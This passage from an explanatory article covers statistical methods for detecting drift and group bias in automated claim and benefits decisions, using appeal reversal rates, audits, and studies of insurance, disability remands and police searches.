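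SHIFT then applies the same split to groups of cases. The operator sets a minimum group size and the largest decline in performance it will tolerate. SHIFT tests whether performance in any group above that size has declined by more than the tolerance because the mix of cases changed. A separate test looks for declines of that size caused by changed error rates. If either test finds one, a second round of tests looks for a small set of variables that could explain it.

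The variables in the data determine what SHIFT can find. If the insurer recorded how documents arrived, SHIFT could attribute Rule A's 6-point rise to the growth in scanned documents; otherwise, the rise would look like a change in error rates. With 1,300 appeals under Rule A, the insurer has enough data to show that the rate rose, but not that it rose by more than 5 points.

In the second round, SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to rule it out. With little data, the tests can rule out hardly any variables, so a long list may just mean a small sample. Singh and colleagues expect a human expert to check the listed variables. In their real-world experiments, corrections based on SHIFT's findings improved the models' performance.

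An insurer that used SHIFT to look for wrong decisions would need audit results from both quarters. If it used only appeals, it could mistake a change in who appealed for a change in error rates.

### WATCH and the method that can answer "incomparable"

SHIFT compares two fixed periods, while WATCH (Prinster, Han, Liu and Saria, 2025) monitors cases as they arrive. WATCH uses the same betting approach as the tests that stay valid however often one checks the results. It scores each case by how badly the model's output fits the right answer, then ranks that score against past scores. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so a run of unusually bad scores is evidence of a change.

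A change in case mix could also produce a run of bad scores, so WATCH applies importance weighting to the past cases. For the insurer, each past appeal under Rule A would get a weight of 0.625 (50% ÷ 80%) and each one under Rule B a weight of 2.5 (50% ÷ 20%). After reweighting, the past reversal rate is 40%. A reversal rate of 40% in the second quarter would therefore be unsurprising, while 43% would slowly build up evidence of a change. A separate monitor uses only the cases themselves to detect any that are unlike past cases.

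Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, takes another approach. Two models try to guess whether a case comes from the old period or the recent one. One sees only the case, and the other sees the case and its right answer. If the right answer makes guessing easier, the relationship between cases and answers must have changed. The method produces two numbers:

- the covariate statistic, which measures how well the periods can be told apart from the cases alone
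- the functional statistic, which measures how much the right answers add

If only the covariate statistic is high, the method reports a "virtual" change, meaning that the case mix has changed. If the functional statistic is high, it reports a "real" change, whether or not the case mix has also changed.

Oda tested the method on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, with a change at the halfway point or no change at all. The comparison included ADWIN, which monitors a model's errors, D3, which monitors only the cases, and Oda's own re-implementation of WATCH:

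| Method | False-alarm rate | Real changes missed | Delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of threshold changes | 56 to 5,320 |
| D3 | 0% | All | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% of threshold changes | 34 to 5,506 |
| Oda's method | 0% | None | 500 to 1,650 |

ADWIN also raised alarms when only the case mix had changed, which would have led an operator to retrain a model that was still right. WATCH was by far the fastest when the change was sharp, with delays of 34 to 51 cases in one type of stream. But it missed three of five changes in a decision threshold, and it raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every alarm setting Oda tried. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to WATCH, since Oda designed the benchmark and it didn't reward WATCH's ability to adapt to mild shifts. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is also compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of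 up to about 9%.

Knowing whether the case mix or the underlying rule had changed saved labeling work. When only the case mix changed, a policy of retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's method did not retrain the model, so it used no labels. When the underlying rule changed, both methods retrained, and accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 60.4% without retraining.

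Changes are harder to detect in appeals than in these streams. The insurer's second quarter, with a 26% reversal rate under Rule A, would have a covariate statistic of about 0.05 and a functional statistic of about 0.002. Oda's functional statistics were between 0.13 and 0.24 in a benchmark of insect recordings with known changes. A method tuned for changes of that size could easily miss a 6-point rise in the reversal rate under one rule.

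The right answers also arrive late. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, the method took 1,000 cases longer to detect real changes but detected case-mix changes as quickly as before. If an insurer's cases and decisions changed together, the method could therefore report a harmless change in case mix for months, until appeals revealed the change in decisions.

### New cases with no past counterpart

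All these methods compare new cases with similar old ones, so they fail when there are none. Suppose the insurer introduces Rule C, for a new type of gene therapy, and the third quarter looks like this:

| | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Rule B | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Rule C | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |

The pooled rate is 18 points higher than in the first quarter. Rule C has no earlier rate, so there is no way to tell whether its 70% is an improvement or a decline. A formula that needs an earlier rate would have to use another rule's, and the result would depend on which rule was chosen.

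Reweighting can't help, because there are no past refusals of gene therapy to reweight. SHIFT considers only groups that are large enough in both periods, so it excludes Rule C.

In Oda's method, the covariate and functional statistics can't add up to more than ln 2, or about 0.69. If old and new cases have almost nothing in common, the covariate statistic is close to 0.69, which forces the functional statistic close to zero whether or not the decisions got worse. When the covariate statistic exceeds 90% of the maximum, the method therefore returns "incomparable", and Oda advises collecting new data or starting again with a new reference period.

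This is a sensible safeguard, but it applies to the whole period at once. Rule C makes up a fifth of the insurer's appeals, and the covariate statistic would be only about 0.12. The method would therefore report a virtual change instead of "incomparable", even though the past contains no evidence about Rule C. Oda's benchmark didn't test the safeguard, because none of the shifts in its artificial streams was large enough to trigger the "incomparable" answer.

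Wang's framework handles Rule C better because it keeps new segments separate. Rules A and B together have a reversal rate of 40% (320 ÷ 800), which is 12 points above the first quarter, and the whole increase comes from their changed mix. Adding Rule C raises the pooled rate by another 6 points. The insurer can report those 6 points as the contribution of a new rule and audit a sample of Rule C refusals to check whether they are right.

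### New York's external appeals

Published figures are rarely detailed enough for any of these methods. In New York, patients whose insurer has refused them twice can usually take the case to independent reviewers. Clark (2026), in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*, reports on a study by Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues of 51,394 of these appeals. The reviewers overturned 38% of refusals in 2019 and 52.5% in 2025.

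The number of appeals per year rose by roughly half between 2019 and 2025, from about 7,000 to about 10,400. These figures are scaled up to full years because the data begin on 31 May 2019 and end on 10 December 2025. The raw counts, 4,128 and 9,805, overstate the increase because they cover much less of 2019 than of 2025. The increase could mean that people became more likely to appeal or that more of them had something to appeal against.

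Case mix could explain part of the rise in the reversal rate. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of the 6,469 refusals of home care, compared with about 42% of all other appealed decisions. If both rates had stayed constant, home care would have had to reach about 29% of appeals to produce the 2025 rate, but its share over the whole period was 13%. Even with no home care appeals, constant rates would have produced a reversal rate of about 42% in 2019, but the actual rate was 38%. A growing share of home care therefore can't explain the whole rise, though other categories may have shifted too.

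The mix of insurers may also have changed. Healthcare Dive reports reversal rates from about 36% at MetroPlus Health Plan to 85% at Centers Plan for Healthy Living. The campaign group People's Action (2025) reports 72% in managed long-term care and 60% in children's insurance. If long-term care plans produced a larger share of the appeals in 2025 than in 2019, the overall rate would have risen even if no insurer had changed its decisions.

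Insurers' own reviews also affect the figures, because only refusals upheld on internal appeal reach the independent reviewers. If insurers had become less willing to reverse their refusals, more strong appeals would have reached those reviewers, and the external reversal rate would have risen even if the first decisions were as good as before.

The study didn't investigate the causes of the rise. One of its authors, Ayesha Rahim, told Clark that without a comparison group they couldn't separate the effect of case types from other explanations. According to Healthcare Dive, the authors nevertheless wrote that the rising figures were a sign that "upstream oversight may not be functioning as intended". They may be right, but a rate for each year, standardised by service and type of insurance, would be better evidence. Blaming AI would also require better evidence. Healthcare Dive mentions that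 insurers increasingly use it to review claims, but the study doesn't connect that use to the rise.

### Exempting reliable providers

Some insurers waive prior authorization for doctors and hospitals whose requests they nearly always approve, for example at least 90% of the time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that these exemptions, known as gold cards, can make an insurer's approval rate look worse, because the remaining requests come from providers with lower approval rates.

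They can also move the reversal rate. Here is an invented insurer before it grants any exemptions:

| | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable providers | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Other providers | 4,000 | 800 | 20% | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% | 110 | 42 | 38% |

After the insurer exempts the reliable providers, only the second row remains. The refusal rate rises from 11% to 20%, while the reversal rate falls from 38% to 30%. The insurer looks stricter and more accurate, although it treats every remaining request as before and refuses 300 fewer requests overall. If reliable providers had won a smaller share of their appeals than other providers, the reversal rate would have risen.

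The insurer cannot standardise to the old mix here because it no longer makes any decisions about the exempt providers. It has to remove them from the earlier figures and compare the figures for the other providers before and after the exemption.

### Three markets with different reviews

KFF's analysis also found that in 2025 the largest US insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people with low incomes), and 43% in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

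Of the three markets, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own refusal. KFF cites a suggestion by the HHS Office of Inspector General that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely. If so, some of the gap comes from how insurers review appeals rather than from the quality of their first decisions.

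Figures for individual companies only partly support this explanation. Centene fits it, having overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the marketplace. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid, where the other insurers' rates ranged from 22% to 48%, so an insurer can evidently have a high reversal rate without automatic outside review.

The markets also cover different services, and the ranking can depend on them. *Variation in medical claim denials* examines bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment, which is a different stage from prior authorization. It reports the share of all initial refusals that insurers later overturned:

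| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid | Commercial insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 60.8% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| Outpatient | 63.6% | 48.7% | 52.8% |
| Inpatient | 58.5% | 65.1% | 72.8% |

Medicare Advantage has the highest reversal rate for professional and outpatient services and the lowest for inpatient care. If half of the refusals concerned professional services and half inpatient care, Medicare Advantage and commercial insurance would have nearly equal overall rates of about 60%. If inpatient care made up more than half, commercial insurance would have the higher rate.

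The Medicare Advantage reversal rates of 80.7% in 2024 and 67% in 2025 also aren't directly comparable. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members because insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received. The 2024 rate counted appeals, so Kaiser had little influence on it because people rarely appeal Kaiser's refusals. In the 2025 average, Kaiser's 40% reversal rate is weighted by its membership, which alone could account for some of the apparent fall.

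### The jump in Social Security remands

A change in reviewers' standards can look like a sudden decline in quality. In the Social Security Administration's list of reasons for sending cases back to its judges, "VE and DOT Not Reconciled" made up 1.9% of the reasons cited in fiscal year 2020 and 1.6% in 2021. It was outside the top ten in 2022 and 2023, then led the list in 2024 with 7.9%.

The label refers to evidence about jobs. Before refusing disability benefits, a judge often has to find that the claimant could do other work. A vocational expert (VE) testifies about which jobs exist, and the judge has to resolve any conflict between that testimony and the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), which the government last updated in 1991. The dictionary still includes jobs such as addressing envelopes by hand or typewriter and sending messages through pneumatic tubes.

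A change of policy probably explains the jump, though the agency hasn't confirmed it. Tom Krause, litigation director of an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports in *Update on Obsolete Jobs* (2023) that the agency told experts in a March 2023 handbook and video to be ready to explain how six outdated jobs are done today. The agency trained its judges in September 2023. In *Update on Obsolete Jobs (Again)* (2024), Krause says he believes this training introduced an informal policy that judges must question the expert before relying on any of the six jobs. His organisation had asked for the training materials but had not received them by February 2024.

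By then its members were seeing more and more remands, typically with a similar paragraph about unresolved conflicts between the expert's evidence and the dictionary. The claimant's lawyer had never raised some of these conflicts, which suggests that the Appeals Council was looking for them itself.

The formal instruction came too late to explain most of the year's remands. The Social Security Administration's *Guidance Regarding the Citation of Certain Occupations at Step Five* is dated 22 June 2024, almost nine months into the fiscal year. It bars judges from relying on certain occupations without evidence of how people do those jobs now and how many exist. An analyst who looked only for formal rule changes would have dated the change at least half a year too late.

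The increase is too large to be a side effect of changes in other reasons. In 2023, the tenth most common reason accounted for 1.9% of citations, so this one had at most that share. According to the Social Security Administration, remands also rose from 15.2% to 18.1% of closed appeals. If the average remand cited as many reasons as before, this reason became at least five times as common per closed appeal. It may also have caused much of the overall rise in remands. If each remand cited only one reason, this one would account for at least 1.1 of the 2.9 percentage points. If remands cited several, it could account for more, but some of those cases would have been remanded anyway.

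Reason codes can easily misclassify this kind of change. The duty to resolve conflicts with the dictionary was already in force, so a reviewer could reasonably record each remand as an original error. But if the Council had accepted the same reasoning a year earlier, the judges' work hadn't become worse. To test this, the agency could take decisions that judges made before the September 2023 training and compare those the Council reviewed before the training with those it reviewed afterwards. If the Council sent back many more similar cases for this reason after the training, its standard must have changed.

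## Testing for bias between groups of parties

An operator may also want to know whether its system treats some groups worse than others, for example by wrongly refusing disabled people more often. Comparing the groups' reversal rates looks like an easy way to find out, but groups also differ in how readily they appeal. In this invented example, reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
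|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| Correct refusals appealed | 160 (20%) | 16 (2%) |
| Reversal rate | 38% (100 ÷ 260) | 76% (50 ÷ 66) |
| Reversals per refusal | 10% | 5% |

In each group, 20% of refusals were wrong. But the reversal rate makes the system look twice as bad for Group 2, and reversals per refusal make it look twice as bad for Group 1.

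100 wrong refusals still stand in Group 1 and 150 in Group 2. The appeals process causes this gap, so the operator should make it easier for Group 2 to appeal rather than change the model to favour Group 2.

### Who appeals and who wins

US patients from racial minorities show a pattern like Group 2's. In a *Health Affairs* study, Michal Horný, Olivia Yu and Alex Hoagland followed 51,299 cases between 2017 and 2019 in which insurers refused to pay for care that privately insured adults had already received. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, minority patients were generally less likely than white patients to contest a refusal, but more likely to win when they or their doctors did.

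The researchers suggest that minority patients may have faced more obstacles to contesting a refusal, such as doctors with too few staff to resubmit claims, or that some may have contested only the refusals that were plainly wrong. Both explanations could be true, and insurers may also have wrongly refused minority patients more often. Claims records can't settle this, because they don't show which uncontested refusals were wrong.

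Patients with household incomes below $50,000 were less likely to contest a refusal. When they did, they won slightly less often than patients with household incomes above $100,000 (48% compared with 52%), according to Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*.

Survey evidence shows the same pattern for income but not for race. For *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), Miranda Yaver surveyed 1,340 US adults and interviewed 110 patients, physicians and former insurance executives. Yaver reports in Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* that each $25,000 drop in household income was associated with a 3-point drop in the chance of appealing. People who underestimated their chances of winning were also less likely to appeal. Black patients on Medicaid and people in worse health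 were less likely than others to win their appeals.

Horný and colleagues studied private insurance, while Yaver's finding about Black patients concerns Medicaid. Yaver's comparison must also rest on few cases, because only 36% of respondents, or about 480 people, had experienced a refusal, and only some of those were Black Medicaid patients who appealed. It would be unwise to assume that minority patients generally win appeals more or less often.

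The researchers also differ on who gets refused in the first place. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) reports that insurers refused 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. Yaver found only modest differences, and says in Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) that affluent people faced more refusals, partly because they get more care. Counting refusals per claim rather than per person could explain much of this disagreement. A person who files ten times as many claims is more likely to have at least one refused, even if the insurer refuses a smaller share of them.

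Who contests a refusal also matters. Horný and colleagues couldn't tell whether the patient or the provider had contested it, and Horný and Hoagland (2026), in *Health Insurance Claim Denials*, note that claims data often lack this information. A difference between groups of patients may therefore come from how their providers' billing offices handle refusals. *Variation in medical claim denials* compares doctors and hospitals that treat many low-income patients with the rest. Insurers eventually paid 46.2% of the refused claims for professional services from the first group and 51.3% from the others. For outpatient care, they paid 57.8% and 50.9%, so the first group wasn't consistently at a disadvantage.

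Surveys can show why people don't appeal, which claims records can't. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports that over half of the low-income adults who left a bill unchallenged didn't know their rights or whom to contact. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024) found that people with less education were less likely to contact a billing office about a bill they disputed or couldn't afford. Horný and colleagues found no link between education and contesting a refusal.

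Surveys probably overstate how often people appeal. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about half of the privately insured adults who reported a refusal in 2025 said they had appealed. Horný and Hoagland cite an appeal rate below 1% for refused claims in individual-market plans in 2023. People probably remember the refusals they fought and forget many of the small ones.

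### Disputes with two sides

In a dispute between two parties, usually only the loser has a reason to appeal. Claimants' appeals therefore concern one set of decisions and respondents' appeals another. Suppose a system settles 1,000 disputes over rental deposits, and tenants and landlords each deserve to win half:

| | Tenants (claimants) | Landlords (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes they should have won | 500 | 500 |
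| Wrongly lost | 80 (16%) | 20 (4%) |
| Share of wrong losses appealed | 10% | 80% |
| Reversals in their favour | 8 | 16 |

The system wrongly decided four times as many disputes against tenants as against landlords, but landlords won twice as many reversals as tenants. Reversal counts alone could therefore suggest, wrongly, that the system is biased against landlords.

Landlords might appeal more because they have lawyers or have been through the process before. The operator should record separately whether each party had a representative at the original decision and at the appeal. Otherwise a tenant who hired a lawyer after losing would count as represented from the start. The operator also needs to identify repeat parties, because the decisions in 200 disputes over one landlord's standard lease may all contain the same mistake.

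In the United States, every death sentence goes automatically to a state high court, which avoids much of the problem of who chooses to appeal. In *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing*, Alesina and La Ferrara (2011) used reversal rates for sentences from 1973 to 1995 to test for bias. They compared cases where the defendants were of the same race but the victims were of different races, because minority and white defendants may have had lawyers of different quality.

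In the automatic appeals, courts reversed 37.7% of minority defendants' sentences when a victim was white and 34.7% when no victim was white. For white defendants, the reversal rate was lower when a victim was white, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. If cases with white victims were harder to judge, errors should have been more common in those cases for both groups of defendants. Alesina and La Ferrara therefore interpret the pattern as consistent with racial bias. The gap for minority defendants was wider in federal review, the last stage, where the rates were 37.5% and 28.4%. But only sentences that had been upheld in the earlier appeals reached federal review, so the gap in the automatic appeals is less affected by selection.

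The test assumes that the higher courts are less biased than the trial courts. It also assumes that, for defendants of a given race, the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the victim's race.

An operator can imitate the automatic appeal by auditing a random sample of decisions. For the deposit disputes, the share of tenants' losses that were wrong might be:

| | Against a repeat landlord | Against a first-time landlord |
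|---|---|---|
| Tenant with a representative | 6% | 9% |
| Tenant without one | 15% | 8% |

When tenants face a repeat landlord, the system makes fewer mistakes for those with representation and more for those without it. If these differences are larger than chance would produce, they suggest that the system treats unrepresented tenants unfairly when they face an experienced opponent. The differences could also arise because repeat landlords keep better records or choose different cases to fight.

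The test would also miss a system that favoured repeat landlords against every kind of tenant, because both rows would point the same way. The operator therefore still needs to compare how often each side wrongly loses, as in the first table.

### Refusal rates and the outcome test

The simplest test for bias, which researchers call a benchmark test, compares how often the system refuses claims from each group. It can suggest bias where there is none, because one group may submit more invalid claims. Adjusting for income or type of claim helps only if the operator has recorded everything relevant.

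The result also depends on whether the operator compares approvals or refusals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In the preventive-care study, insurers approved 97.89% of the poorest households' claims and 98.98% of the richest households'. The ratio is 0.99, which easily passes, even though insurers refused the poorest households' claims about twice as often.

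In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how decisions turn out for different groups. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be requiring Black applicants to be safer risks. For an insurer or benefits agency, the outcome is whether a refusal was right. If refusals are wrong more often for one group, the system may be refusing that group on weaker evidence.

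But the outcome test can also find bias where there is none. Suppose a system refuses every claim that is at least 50% likely to be invalid, whoever files it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 5% likely to be invalid | 900 | 900 |
| Claims 95% likely to be invalid | 100 | 0 |
| Claims 60% likely to be invalid | 0 | 100 |
| Refused | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals that are wrong | 5% | 40% |

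The system applies the same standard to everyone, but its refusals of Group B are wrong eight times as often. The test is misleading here because it averages over all refusals, including those far from the 50% cut-off. Only cases near the cut-off show what standard the system applies. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

Group B still has reason to complain, since 40 of its members lost benefits they deserved, compared with five in Group A. The operator could ask for more evidence before refusing a doubtful claim. That would help everyone whose case is unclear, especially members of Group B.

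### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, designed the threshold test to estimate the standard itself. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They assume that an officer searches a driver whenever the chance of finding contraband, such as drugs or weapons, is above some threshold. The test estimates that threshold for each racial group, and how the chance of finding contraband varies among the group's drivers.

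| Driver | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

By these estimates, officers needed about half as much suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers as to search white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often (16%) than searches of white drivers (13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested the opposite, with estimated search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband. Those searches often succeed, so they raise the average success rate without showing what standard officers applied in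 doubtful cases.

For refusals, the threshold is the lowest probability of invalidity at which the system refuses a claim. The operator would need, for each office or region, each group's refusal rate and the share of that group's refusals that an audit found correct.

That still may not be enough data. Each group in each office provides two numbers but has three unknowns: the average risk, how widely the risk varies, and the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns by assuming that race and department affect the risk separately. With R groups and D offices, this leaves 2(D + R − 1) + DR unknowns and 2DR observed numbers. Three groups in five offices have 29 unknowns and 30 observed numbers, but two groups always have two more unknowns than observed numbers, however many offices are included. An operator that compares only disabled and non-disabled claimants would therefore rely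 partly on the model's statistical assumptions. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar criticism and adds that the test takes considerable statistical skill to run.

### The robust test

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the benchmark and outcome tests. Their test finds bias only when both point in the same direction. For refusals it works like this:

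| Which group is refused more often? | Whose refusals are wrong more often? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | Group B | Suggests bias against Group B |
| Group B | Group A | Inconclusive |
| Group A | Group B | Inconclusive |
| Group A | Group A | Suggests bias against Group A |

A lower threshold for refusing Group B would explain why its claims are refused more often and why those refusals are wrong more often. A difference in how many of its claims are invalid would not explain both. If Group B had more invalid claims, an unbiased system would refuse it more often, but those refusals would also be right more often. If it had fewer, its refusals might be wrong more often, but there would be fewer of them.

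Gaebler and Goel prove this under the assumption that Group B's share of claims either keeps rising or keeps falling as claims go from clearly valid to clearly invalid. This assumption tends to hold when the two groups are about equally hard to judge.

The earlier example violates the assumption, because Group B makes up half of the safest claims, all of the doubtful ones and none of the clearly invalid ones. The test is still inconclusive, as it should be, because the system refuses both groups equally often. But if 120 of Group B's 1,000 claims had been doubtful instead of 100, the system would have refused Group B more often and been wrong more often, so the test would have found bias even though both groups faced the same 50% cut-off.

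Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in real data on lending, law school, bail and police searches. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it found bias. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It suggested bias in searches against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested bias against white people, relative to Black people, at about a third of the agencies.

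An inconclusive result doesn't show that the system is unbiased, because when one group has far more invalid claims than the other, the two tests agree only if the difference in treatment is large.

The robust test also needs unbiased outcomes, and appeals don't provide them. Suppose the system in the opening example refused 10% of Group 1's claims and 12% of Group 2's. An operator that used the reversal rates of 38% and 76% as outcomes would find bias against Group 2. It would not find this bias if it used the audit results, which are 20% for both groups.

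The US insurance studies could easily lead to the same mistake. Insurers refused 2.04% of preventive-care claims from Black patients and 2.44% from Hispanic patients, compared with 1.13% from white patients. In the *Health Affairs* study, minority patients also won more often when they contested a refusal. If they contested only their strongest cases, they would win more often even if insurers made the same share of mistakes for everyone. The results may therefore not show bias, even though both halves of the robust test seem to point to it.

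### Comparing audited cases with similar confidence scores

With confidence scores, the operator can compare like with like. It audits random refusals from each group in each confidence band, and checks whether the same score means the same thing for both. Here reviewers have checked 400 refusals per group in each band:

| Confidence | Group A, wrong | Group B, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
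| Low | 40% | 41% | 1 point (± 6.8) |
| Medium | 24% | 26% | 2 points (± 6.0) |
| High | 8% | 16% | 8 points (± 4.5) |

High-confidence refusals are wrong twice as often for Group B. If the operator issues those refusals without human review, it in effect holds Group B to a different standard, even though the cut-off is the same.

This is stronger evidence than reversal rates because the auditors choose cases at random, whether or not anyone appealed. It's also stronger than a comparison of overall error rates, which can also differ because of infra-marginality alone. Suppose 40%, 24% and 8% of refusals were wrong in the three bands for both groups, but Group B had more unclear cases. If the bands held 10%, 30% and 60% of Group A's refusals and 30%, 40% and 30% of Group B's, the overall error rates would be 16% for Group A and 24% for Group B.

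The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within a band. If the average score in the high band were 0.98 for Group A and 0.92 for Group B, the scores would predict error rates of 2% and 8%, which would account for 6 points of the 8-point gap. The operator should therefore use narrow bands or compare each group's error rate with the rate its average score predicts.

Jung and colleagues developed this idea into a method called risk-adjusted regression. It uses all available information, including race, to estimate how likely each decision is to be justified, then compares groups at the same level of risk. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. The gap was much larger than in an ordinary regression that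 adjusted for every recorded characteristic.

Adjusting for every difference between groups can hide bias. Jung and colleagues cite a US company that required a high school diploma for promotion, although it had little to do with the work. Among employees with the same education, Black and white workers might have had similar chances of promotion, but the requirement excluded many Black workers. An insurer could make the same error by comparing groups only among cases decided under Rule A (missing documents). If disabled patients found it harder to get the documents, Rule A would affect them more, and the comparison would miss that effect.

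The confidence score can hide bias too. Suppose the system reads handwritten forms badly, so it assigns low scores to claims from older people and refuses many of them. Those refusals might be wrong no more often than other low-confidence refusals, in which case the comparison within bands would show no bias. To detect this, the operator has to audit approvals as well and calculate what share of each group's valid claims the system refused.

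A replay test can check for one kind of bias without an audit. Barach's method re-scores a job application after replacing protected characteristics, and features that closely track them, with those of an advantaged group. If the decision changes, those details determined it. An insurer could do the same with names and addresses. But the method can't detect the influence of features the operator didn't think to replace, and a changed decision doesn't show which of the two decisions was right.

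### Monitoring for bias over time

Operators can also monitor differences between groups continuously. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses three standards, which need different data:

| Standard | What should be equal between groups | Needs an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of claims refused | No |
| Conditional statistical parity | The share refused among claims alike in some relevant way, such as type of treatment | No |
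| Equalized odds | The share refused among valid claims, and the share refused among invalid ones | Yes |

Early differences mean little. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of an employer that has seen three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from the first and two from the second. The hiring rates differ by 33 percentage points, but after six decisions that is not evidence of anything. With a single test on a date chosen in advance, these numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level:

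| Difference to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 33% of claims refused | 3,760 claims |
| 5% and 10% of refusals wrong | 430 audited refusals |
| 5% and 8% of refusals wrong | 1,060 audited refusals |
| 5% and 6% of refusals wrong | 8,160 audited refusals |

A benefits agency with 500 claims a day, split evenly between two groups, could check refusal rates every 15 days. Checking error rates takes much longer because someone has to re-decide every case.

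A difference between groups is harder to detect when one group is small. If only 10% of refusals concern Group B, a simple random sample would need about 6,900 audits to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8%. Oversampling Group B so that it makes up half the sample would reduce this to about 2,110.

If the operator checks the results every week, it needs a method that allows for repeated checks. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate of bias after every decision. Some of these monitors have an error bound that holds only at any one moment. An operator that plans to act the first time the monitor shows bias needs one whose bound holds at all moments together.

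*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same betting approach as the tests for rising reversal rates. In a simple version, the operator audits one refusal from each group at a time. If only Group B's refusal was wrong, the operator multiplies an imaginary stake by 1.25. If only Group A's was wrong, the multiplier is 0.75. Otherwise the stake stays the same. The bet is fair when the groups' error rates are equal, so the operator can again raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

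If the true error rates are 5% and 8%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 800 pairs on average, and within about 1,200 pairs four times out of five. Chugg and colleagues' methods also work when the operator samples some cases more heavily than others or changes its sampling plan partway through, as most audits will.

A system's treatment of different groups can change even when the system doesn't. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor revalues each area every three years. The assessor had long overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for 10% more had a valuation about 4.3% lower as a share of its price. Over the next few years, prices rose faster in cheaper neighbourhoods, and the figure fell to about 3.6% before the assessor revalued any homes.

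The county then introduced a machine-learning model, which halved the overvaluation of cheaper homes in Chicago in 2021 but made no detectable difference to it in the southern suburbs in 2023. Evaluating the model in only one of these areas would have been misleading. Liu concludes that audits should be timed to follow changes in the market, as well as being held at regular intervals. A benefits agency could face a similar problem if it used a fixed housing allowance while rents rose faster in some areas than in others. It should check for bias when rents diverge, even if it hasn't updated its system.

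### When the operator doesn't know who belongs to which group

Many operators don't record race, disability or income. Insurance claims data usually lack these details too. According to an article in the Kiowa County Press, the insurance researchers linked the claims to information from self-reports, purchase records and voter registries. Few operators could do this, and many would be uncomfortable trying.

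Asking parties which group they belong to is usually the most accurate way to find out. The form should say that the answer is optional and won't affect the decision, and the operator should store the answers where the system can't read them. The operator should ask everyone when they apply, because asking only on the appeal form would leave out the groups of people who don't appeal.

Some people won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Instead of guessing which group they belong to, the operator can calculate limits. Suppose auditors check 1,000 refusals:

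| | Audited | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
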